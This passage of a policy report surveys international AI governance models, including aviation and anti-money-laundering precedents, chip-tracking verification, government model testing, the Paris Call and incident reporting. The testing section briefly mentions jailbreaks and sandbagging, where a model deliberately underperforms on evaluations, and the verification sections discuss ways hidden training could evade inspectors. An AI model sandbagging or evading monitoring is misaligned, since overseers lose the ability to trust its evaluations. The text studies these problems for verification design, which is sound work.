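The FAA rates a country's regulator, so a poor rating hurts careful airlines as well as careless ones. This gives careful airlines a strong reason to press their own governments for more inspectors. China and the European Union also make recognition depend on ICAO standards, according to Trager, Harack and colleagues' *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). States that do badly can also get help. After ICAO found serious problems in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff.

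### Financial rules without a treaty

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It has about 40 members, no founding treaty and no power to fine anyone. Its 40 recommendations cover matters such as how banks must identify their customers and whether the police can find out who really owns a company. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to following them, though most are not full members. Ho and colleagues observe that many non-members adopt the standards because they see doing so as in their own interest. Part of the reason is that FATF publicly lists countries that fall short.

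The process begins with a peer review. Officials from other countries read the laws of the country under review, visit it and write a report, which FATF's members or a regional partner body then discuss and adopt. The reviewers mark separately whether the laws match the 40 recommendations and whether they achieve 11 practical results, such as confiscating criminals' money. A country with excellent laws can therefore still get low marks for results.

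If serious weaknesses remain after a period for corrections, FATF can put the country on one of two public lists. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their problems under increased monitoring. According to BusinessNow.mt, a Maltese business site, the "black list" is for high-risk countries that are not actively working with FATF to fix theirs. FATF does not ask other governments to impose sanctions on grey-listed countries, but banks read the list and may ask customers in those countries for more paperwork, charge them more or drop them.

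Estimates of the damage vary widely:

- A study of payment messages between banks from 2004 to 2014 found that listed countries received up to 10% less money from abroad, according to White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, a law firm's survey of the research. It found no matching fall in money going out.
- Another study in the same survey, covering 2010 to 2015, found that banks' cross-border liabilities fell by about 16%.
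- Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund, found a large and statistically significant fall in capital inflows. The average was 7.6% of GDP.
- *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, puts the fall in banking and capital inflows at 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP.

White & Case gives the 7.6% figure simply as a share of GDP, but The Shift News' *Malta's foreign capital inflow could drop by €250m if greylisted* takes it as a share of quarterly GDP, or about €247 million for Malta in 2021. A share of annual GDP would have been close to €1 billion. Even on the lower reading, the IMF estimate is three to six times the Inter-American Development Bank's. The studies agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size, which is hard to measure. Countries on the list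 tend to have other problems that also deter investors, so estimates can overstate the effect of listing. They can also understate it, because firms may start to withdraw during the review, before the listing, and a comparison of the weeks before and after listing would miss this.

A finance minister can want to avoid FATF's list without a precise estimate of what a listing would do. FATF listed Malta in June 2021 and removed it a year later, after Malta had tightened enforcement against companies that hid their true owners. Trager and colleagues cite figures showing that 36% of countries complied with the 40 recommendations in 2012 and 76% did in 2022. That is a large increase for rules without legal force, although fear of listing may not explain all of it. Trager and colleagues add that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen, so there is much better evidence that FATF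 has changed laws than that it has reduced crime.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) works because a country's foreign income passes through banks, and each bank has its own reasons to avoid risky clients. An AI body modelled on it would need companies in a similar position. Cloud providers and chip suppliers are the obvious candidates, since developers of large models depend on them.

### Certifying jurisdictions for AI

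Trager and colleagues, a group that included academics and two Microsoft employees, drew on ICAO, FATF and the International Maritime Organization to design an International AI Organization. It would certify states, or more exactly jurisdictions, and leave the companies to national regulators. The proposal covers civilian AI only. It works in four steps:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for how a state regulates frontier AI, in consultation with national regulators, companies and outside experts.
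2. Each state puts the standards into its own law and licenses the companies on its territory.
3. The organisation checks whether the laws exist and whether the regulator can enforce them, as FATF's reviewers do, and then grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Certified states restrict trade in AI with states that have no certificate.

In one version of the standard, a state would have to issue three kinds of licence. The first covers the development and release of any model above a set amount of training compute (10^24 FLOP in the 2023 example, which frontier models have since far exceeded). Before training began, the developer would describe the data, hardware and method to its national regulator, and it or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. The second is for the developer, which would have to show that it can protect its models from theft and has followed earlier rules. The third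 is for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Their operators would account for every chip they bought, report customers who trained frontier models and refuse service to unlicensed developers.

A small state that cannot afford such a regulator could ask the international organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, while keeping the power to punish them.

If an international body certifies states instead of inspecting companies directly, the most sensitive information stays within each country. An American regulator would see how an American developer trains its models, while the international staff would see only how the regulator works. The American and Chinese governments are more likely to accept this than foreign inspectors in their countries' laboratories.

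The certificates would be enforced through trade. Certified states would refuse imports of any product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified state, and they could also refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified states. In the stricter version, a state has to write these restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. Punishment would then be automatic, and governments would have to act to stop it, whereas normally each government hopes that others will take on the burden of punishing an offender. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would be harder to launch, and that the departure of one or two large markets could lead others to leave as well.

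They support the reliance on trade with a 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most international treaties, except those about trade and finance, had failed to produce their intended effects. This support is weaker than it first appears, because a treaty that governs trade differs from a safety treaty that restricts trade as a punishment. But the review also found that enforcement provisions were the only design choice that seemed likely to make other kinds of treaty work better.

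The restrictions would have to comply with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which allow measures to protect life, health or national security. A WTO panel would probably ask how important the goal was, how much the measure contributed to it, how far it restricted trade and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect well-designed controls to pass. Much would depend on the last question, since a ban on an uncertified state's medical AI would be hard to defend if the importing country could test the product itself.

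### Where the comparison with aviation fails

Every government benefits from safe aircraft, and no great power gains when a rival's airliners crash. With AI, however, the leading states want to stay ahead of each other, and some might use an international monitoring body to learn what foreign developers can do. Trager and colleagues regard this as a real obstacle. Writing the standards could also reveal secrets. Suppose a developer finds a method that cuts the computing power needed for a given model tenfold. The organisation would need to know about the method to set a sensible compute threshold, but disclosing it might expose it to the developer's competitors. The organisation could let a state recommend a standard without explaining it, but other states would then have less reason to agree.

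An aircraft also has to land somewhere, and officials can inspect it there, but anyone with an internet connection can use a model that runs on a server abroad. A stolen or freely published model can also be copied at almost no cost. An import ban would be even harder to apply to ordinary goods made with uncertified models, because a car whose engineers used an uncertified coding model looks exactly like one whose engineers did not. Forestry schemes solve a similar problem by certifying every company that handles the timber, but doing the same for software would be an enormous task in 2026. Export controls on chips look much more workable than import controls because chips are physical objects from a few manufacturers.

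Denying market access works best as a sanction against states that matter least to frontier AI, because states that supply leading models have market power too. The United States can refuse new flights from Bangladesh with little harm to itself, but a country that banned American models would deprive its own companies of some of the best tools available.

Speed is also a problem. ICAO takes about two years to turn a proposal into a standard. At the pace the UN Scientific Panel reported, the tasks AI agents can complete would become 11 to 64 times longer in that time. Aviation regulators could also base their rules on decades of crash investigations, whereas AI researchers do not yet agree on what would show that a frontier model is safe. Trager and colleagues would therefore begin only once states agreed sufficiently on minimum standards.

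Aviation also shows the risk of relying on another country's regulator. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX, and authorities elsewhere largely relied on its judgement. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the type two days before the FAA did. A system that leaves American AI developers to American regulators and Chinese developers to Chinese ones would have the same weakness, and the pressure to protect a national champion is probably stronger in AI.

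### The AI rules that exist

The only binding treaty devoted to AI so far is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A framework convention sets out principles and creates a decision-making body, but leaves detailed duties to later agreements. The Council of Europe's convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU, but not China.

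The convention was not yet in force because it had only one ratification, from the EU on 15 May 2026. It needs five, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three. Once the convention has the ratifications it needs, it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if the other four had all arrived in the first week of December 2026, it would not have bound anyone before April 2027.

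The convention's effect on frontier developers will depend on what each party chooses. The duties apply directly to public authorities, such as a ministry that uses AI to rank benefit claims, and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a party can either apply the same duties or address the risks by other means. Norway chose to apply the duties, the EU will apply them through its existing AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence at all. Parties will report to a conference of all the parties, but no court or inspectorate can overrule them. On Erdélyi and Goldsmith's scale, the convention would be binding but rather imprecise, and it would give third parties little authority.

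Governments adopted the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024, by which time 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, had signed up. The principles ask for AI that is, among other things, transparent, secure and accountable, but they are a political commitment with no penalty for breaking it. The OECD's public database of national AI policies shows that governments have been active, but it is not evidence that anyone complies with the principles. The OECD's definition of an AI system has had a clearer legal effect, because the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both use wording close to it.

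The G7's Hiroshima process, which Japan began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, such as testing models before release and reporting serious incidents. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to help monitor the code. Since February 2025, developers have been able to answer a common set of questions about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. The reports make companies easier to compare, and a false statement could embarrass a company later. But nobody checks the answers, and developers can choose not to take part.

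Outside checks are more common with the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage AI. A company hires an independent auditor, who issues a certificate if the company meets the requirements, and an accreditation body oversees the auditor. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that such certificates could verify that companies put abstract standards into practice, spare them duplicate checks in several countries and give public buyers an easy way to favour safer products. For that to work across borders, the networks through which countries recognise each other's auditors would have to extend to AI.

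A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's management system and does not prove that any particular model is safe. The company must have assessed its risks, but an auditor can approve the management system without testing the models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the standard is not "harmonised" under the EU's AI Act, so a certified company's systems are not presumed to comply with the Act, and the company must show separately that they do. Standards for testing models are at an earlier stage, though governments and companies promised common evaluation standards in the Paris Call, a declaration they signed on 9 November 2026.

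Voluntary standards can become legally binding. India has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, and any government can require it by law or in its contracts. WTO rules also push states to base their technical regulations on existing international standards, so a country that writes stricter AI rules may have to justify them to its trading partners. This gives the committees that draft ISO standards more influence than the standards' voluntary status suggests, and gives companies good reason to send their engineers to the meetings.

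None of the four AI instruments has a compliance record comparable with ICAO's scores or FATF's ratings. The convention has had nothing to enforce yet, and the OECD and Hiroshima reports rely largely on what governments and companies choose to disclose. ISO certificates come closest, but auditors issue them only to organisations that request them. ICAO and FATF built their records by sending outside reviewers, with the reviewed country's consent, and publishing the findings. Governments could arrange similar reviews of national AI regulators before they agree on any trade sanctions, and at much lower cost.

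## How compliance could be inspected and models tested

ICAO's auditors and FATF's reviewers judge how well a government regulates. The IAEA, the nuclear agency, also sends inspectors into facilities to count and measure nuclear material. Many proposals for verifying an AI agreement would track computer chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium. Chips are easier to trace than nuclear material in some ways, but counting them reveals much less about what their owner is doing.

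### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

The IAEA calls its checks "safeguards". States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, so that others can see that none of it has gone into a bomb. The work follows an annual cycle, according to IAEA's *Safeguards explained*, and in outline it runs like this:

1. Declaration. The state reports all its nuclear material and the design of every facility that holds any. It then reports what enters and leaves each facility.
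2. Accounting. The operator counts and measures everything on site and draws up an itemised list with the type, quantity, form and location of the material.
3. Seals and cameras. Inspectors put tamper-proof seals on containers and install cameras, so that they need not measure everything again if nobody has touched it.
4. Inspection. Inspectors count items such as fuel assemblies, take their own measurements and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records, as Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes.
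5. Report. The IAEA draws a conclusion about each state, and its Director General reports to the Board of Governors, on which 35 member states sit. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it refers the case to the UN Security Council.

The accounting uses a simple equation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should have 550 kg left. If inspectors find 548 kg, they have to decide whether measurement error explains the missing 2 kg. They compare the gap with the "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. In a very large plant, measurement error alone can exceed this. A 1% error on 8,000 kg a year is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities,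 so inspectors at such plants rely heavily on seals and cameras.

According to IAEA (2015), the agency carried out more than 2,700 inspections and similar visits in 2014, which took about 13,000 days in the field. Safeguards cost €131 million from the regular budget and almost €32 million in extra contributions. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported that the IAEA drew conclusions for 2024 about 175 of the 190 states under safeguards. The other 15 still had an old version of a simplified agreement for states with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA's Board had recognised that version as a weakness in 2005.

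Until the 1990s, the IAEA mostly checked whether states' declarations were correct and did much less to check whether they were complete. Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and inspectors had found its declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it at a site they had been visiting for years. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, this discovery and similar problems in North Korea and South Africa led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept the Protocol declare more, including some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit undeclared locations at short notice and take swabs, which can reveal traces of uranium years later. But the Protocol is voluntary, and for states that have not accepted it, the IAEA concludes only that the declared material has stayed in peaceful use.

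The comparison with AI also has a political limit. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, including the United States and China, accept inspections only at facilities they choose to offer. An agreement on frontier AI would have to begin with the United States and China. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is the closer precedent, because each side let the other's inspectors in.

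### Chips in place of plutonium

Training a model takes chips, data and algorithms, but inspectors can count only the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. So a secret factory for frontier AI chips is not a realistic danger at present, unlike secret uranium enrichment plants, which have existed.

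In other respects chips are a poor substitute:

- Inspectors can measure how highly a state has enriched its uranium. A chip looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.
- Uranium leaves traces that a swab can pick up. A finished training run leaves none on the chip once the operator has cleared its memory.
- The 8 kg figure has a basis in physics, whereas nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous.

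*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 of the IAEA's tools. It rates a public database of open-source information as highly feasible, because researchers could build one without anybody's consent. The IAEA's own database collects news, papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand. The paper rates voluntary reports by developers as moderately feasible. It gives a low feasibility rating, for now, to an itemised hardware inventory, the closest match to the list central to nuclear accounting, because no international body has the power to demand one.

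### The proposed layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four parts. Inspectors have to know that declared work is what the operator says it is, that the resulting models have the properties the rules require, that no known data centre has done undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. Iraq passed the nuclear equivalent of the first test while it had hidden nuclear facilities.

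The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction and wants governments to halt its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Many who reject such a halt could still use parts of the draft's inspection system in a milder treaty.

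**Chip registers.** Under MIRI's draft, every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared site within 120 days. Each state would submit a register of these chips, with locations and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. It would announce transfers 14 days ahead, and broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

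New chips would be easier to track than older ones, because inspectors could follow them from the factory, while older chips are already spread around the world. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which it traced 15.7 million to a company. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

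Someone might also move a registered chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location from a distance. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two thousandths of a second means the chip is at most 300 km from the server. Export officials could try this now, before any treaty exists.

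**Declared sites and inspections.** Inspectors would visit data centres, compare the chips with the register and look for undeclared equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible today, but they need many staff, and inspectors cannot see what happens between them. Satellites can help find undeclared sites. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large water-cooled equipment, which looks odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled units as a hotel or hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and none below.

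**Workload checks.** Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing, ideally without seeing a company's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford study, describes a scheme that uses cryptographic "commitments". A commitment is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. It does not reveal the file, but anyone who later receives the file can use it to check that the file is the original. While a job runs, equipment in the data centre makes commitments to the job's code and data. Later, the operator sends the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Software there checks that the files match the commitments and tests whether the job followed the rules, and only the result leaves the neutral data centre.

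Some leading chips already have security features that could produce the commitments. Adding new features would take years, and it would be hard to convince a rival that they had no hidden purpose, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues see more promise in separate devices on the network cables between chips. These do not need the latest technology, so two rivals could manufacture them together, and development might take only months. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents only a schematic design for such a device.

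Inspectors could also use sensors to measure electricity use, which would show roughly how much work the chips had done, and compare this with the declared jobs. If those jobs accounted for only 70% of the work, the operator would have to explain the other 30%. Inspectors would then repeat a few short, randomly chosen stretches of a declared training run on a computer they trusted and check whether the results matched. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies electrical measurements to this problem, using recordings that include training hidden among ordinary customer requests. Hiding training this way is realistic because a large data centre serves customers all day.

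**Interviews and whistleblowers.** A large secret project needs many people, and any of them might talk. Suppose each has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, with 200 staff, and 18% with 20. The chances would not really be independent, since a government running a secret project would choose loyal people and watch them. Baker and colleagues therefore say it is unclear how effective whistleblowing and interviews are. But neither needs new technology, and states could add what their intelligence agencies find.

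### What a large training run would show

The case for counting chips rests on arithmetic. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP, the level at which California's 2025 law on frontier AI begins to apply. An H100 can in theory carry out almost 10^15 operations per second, but large runs sustain about 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. So:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

With 100,000 chips, the run takes 29 days. Those chips would cost around $3 billion at 2025 prices and draw about 100 megawatts. Such a site would be very hard to hide from satellites, the electricity company and the chip suppliers. A developer could use fewer chips, but with 1,000 the run would take almost eight years.

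Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. The table shows how long it would take to match today's 10^26 FLOP model if that trend continued and the chips stayed the same.

| H100s | Approximate power | Today | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 3 days | 9 hours |
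| 10,000 | 10 MW | 9.5 months | 32 days | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 11 months | 36 days |
| 16 | 16 kW | 495 years | 55 years | 6 years |

Satellites can still find most undisguised 10-megawatt sites, so today's model is fairly easy to police. But within four years, a site that looks like a hotel from above could match it in just over a month, and faster chips would shorten the times further. A treaty could lower its threshold every year to keep up, but each reduction would bring more and smaller sites under inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail well before the monitoring of known ones.

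A treaty could fail even if only a small share of the world's chips went missing. A cluster of 100,000 chips is 0.5% of the 20.2 million in the world, so a small percentage error in the accounts could conceal enough chips to matter, as with the large plutonium plant. A million missing chips could, in principle, complete the 10^26 FLOP run in three days, though hiding them all in one place would be close to impossible.

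The chips used to train a large model might not have to be in one place. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will learn to spread training across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each could then do the work of one with 100,000. MIRI's draft closes this legal gap by counting chips as one cluster if they work together over a network, wherever they are, but inspectors would still have to detect that a hundred ordinary-looking buildings were being used together.

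Developers also use more and more compute after the initial training, both to train finished models further and to let them reason for longer before answering. A limit on the initial run covers neither. MIRI's draft adds a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. By the same arithmetic, 100 chips, which fit in a shipping container, reach this limit in 29 days. Nobody could reliably find every such container, and the weights of many capable models are already public. Longer reasoning is not training, so inspectors would have to monitor ordinary use, which Scher and colleagues concede would be more invasive.

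To deal with algorithmic progress, they would restrict the research itself. They call this "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, since otherwise even home computers would eventually become dangerous. Inspectors would interview researchers, of whom they think only thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills. The research restriction looks like the weakest part of the draft, because a better training method may be a few pages of mathematics, which inspectors cannot count or seal. Treaties that depend on compute limits may work only for a limited time, in which case their main use is to gain time.

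### What exists and what is missing

The components are at very different stages.

| Component | Position in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Researchers can trace most chips to an owner | No body can demand a full inventory |
| Site inspections | Technically ready | Staff, and permission to enter |
| Satellite searches | Work above about 10 MW | Small or disguised sites |
| Security features on chips | Available on some leading chips | Resistance to attacks by states |
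| Network devices | Designs | Working devices and trials |
| Power sensors with repeated runs | Early measurements and methods | Detecting fake records; trusted computers for the repeats |
| Neutral data centre | A proposal | A design that two rivals would trust |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Could start now | Protection for staff, above all in closed societies |

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They thought agreements to pool resources could already be verified, while detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain difficult to verify even after five years. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful, provided that researchers solve a long list of technical problems. Neither group predicts that governments will pay for the work, and the network and sensor proposals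 of 2026 still need to be built and tested against determined cheats.

Verification can also do harm. Inspectors could leak trade secrets or military information, and whoever controls a system that can switch off chips has a great deal of power. MIRI's draft would let officials see a developer's full training code and have supervised access to its data. The Oxford scheme is designed largely to avoid such access, but it depends on far less mature technology. For the next few years, states would have to either accept intrusive inspections, which could begin soon, or wait for someone to build more discreet methods.

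### How governments test models

Even perfect records of chips would not show whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, so somebody has to test the model. Britain and the United States set up government institutes for this purpose after the Bletchley summit of November 2023, and other countries followed. In May 2024, ten countries and the EU backed closer cooperation in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

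The evaluation network grew out of that statement and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The member institutes develop tests, compare methods and examine models, sometimes before release. In late 2024, for example, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which the companies had voluntarily agreed to. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because the AI Act gives it the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models.

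The network's early joint exercises revealed as much about the tests as about the models:

- In 2024, members put the same questions to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Small differences in how each institute set up the test affected the scores.
- The next exercise covered two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, and they held up worst against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round them. Automated grading did not always match human judgement, so people had to check it.
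- In 2025, members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks. They found that they had to read the records of what an agent had done, since an agent that fails at a harmful task through incompetence can get the same score as one that refuses.

If two competent institutes can get different scores from the same model, a government accused of breaking a treaty limit will blame the method. Any treaty that relies on tests therefore needs common procedures first, and the network is the obvious place to work them out. But the network is not an inspectorate, because it has no treaty and cannot make a company hand over a model. The first two exercises used models that anyone could download.

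A developer or state that wants to deceive testers might submit a safer model than the one it uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore treats the authenticity of evaluations as a separate goal of verification. Cryptographic commitments could help by showing that the tested and deployed models are the same. They would not help against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open problems of model evaluation.

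### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 came out of a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains three sets of commitments.

- Evaluation. Signatories will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. It will concentrate on cyber attacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository of methods and results. They also recognise the evaluation network's role in making results comparable.
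- Responsibility. Signatories will comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. Governments accept that the law must clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Developers will disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and install mechanisms to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. They also promise clear internal governance with independent oversight, and acknowledge the risk that people will strip the safeguards from openly released models.
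- Information. Signatories will share information and work on incident reports and early warnings. Governments will offer confidential channels through which whistleblowers can raise concerns without retaliation.

The published lists of signatories differ. The one in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, from the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Both include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia, but only the Canadian list includes Sakana AI. The Canadian list also has four civil society signatories: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri. Others can still sign the declaration.

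The Dutch version of the declaration and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need "tangible and immediate results", but the Canadian version leaves that word out. The omission changes little in practice, because nothing else in the declaration explains how anyone would verify compliance.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that nobody can enforce the Call. It sets no shared limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. Presenting the sponsors' case on the day of the signing, Macron said that the participants had made commitments on all three of his priorities: independent public evaluation, shared alerts after serious incidents and responsibility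 for developers. His stated aim was safety "guaranteed by the commitment of each", which is an argument for voluntary promises and does not answer CeSIA's objection.

The wording supports CeSIA. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that allows little outside testing now could claim it need not allow more. The promise to follow national safety standards means little where a country has none. But some commitments are specific enough that outsiders will be able to check whether the repository exists, whether companies publish results in a common format, and whether governments have opened channels for whistleblowers. Those channels would also give a future treaty one of the layers that Baker and colleagues describe.

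Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The United States and China are both members, and they may find it easier to agree there on common test methods than on inspectors in their data centres.

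## How incidents and emergencies could be reported across borders

Inspectors and testers will miss some problems, and when an AI system causes trouble in another country, the government there needs to hear about it quickly. States already have treaties for reporting nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks to each other. In each case, they wrote the current version after a government had taken too long to share what it knew.

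### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off a radiation alarm, and Swedish officials soon suspected a Soviet source. Moscow announced the accident that evening. The IAEA's member states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

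The state with jurisdiction over a reactor or other facility must report when radioactive material escapes, or probably will, and could cross a border in amounts that matter for safety in another country. It must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and every state that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then supply what it knows about the cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and the steps it is taking to protect people. Recipients may use this information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence, and they can ask for more.

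The convention sets no deadline in hours, and the reporting state judges for itself whether a release matters abroad. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied any accident and no state sent a notification. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were harmless, so a government could argue that the duty had never arisen. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

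### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations are more exact. Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote them in 2005, two years after China had been slow to report the lung disease SARS. A report becomes an international emergency in these steps:

1. National officials assess an urgent local report within 48 hours.
2. They ask whether the event has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread abroad, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, they must report it. They must always report certain diseases, including smallpox and SARS, even if there is only one case.
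3. A national office that is on duty at all hours notifies WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.
4. WHO may also act on news stories and other unofficial sources. It asks the country to verify them, and the country owes it a first reply within 24 hours. If the country turns down an offer of help, WHO can warn other states when the risk justifies it.
5. WHO's Director-General consults a committee of outside experts and decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern".
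6. The Director-General then recommends measures, such as screening at airports. Governments are free to ignore them.

With COVID-19, most of these steps went slowly. A hospital doctor in Wuhan had reported unusual pneumonia cases to local health officials by 27 December 2019. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website. It asked China for verification on 1 January and got information on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. By then, Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus or were about to, but the genome became public only on 11 January. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus passed between people. WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. The Director-General declared one on 30 January, when 18 other countries had cases. Many governments still did little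 until March, and an independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 described February 2020 as a lost month.

WHO's members amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm for a disease that is spreading widely and threatens to overwhelm health systems. States also set up a committee to oversee implementation and a mechanism to help poorer countries pay for it. They kept the 24-hour deadline and did not allow WHO to investigate in a country without that country's consent. The amendments therefore address slow reactions to an alarm more than slow reporting before it. The United States rejected them in July 2025.

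Governments that report promptly can also suffer for it. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted flights from southern Africa. Experiences like this give health ministers a reason to delay reporting until they have more test results.

### The channel between the United States and China

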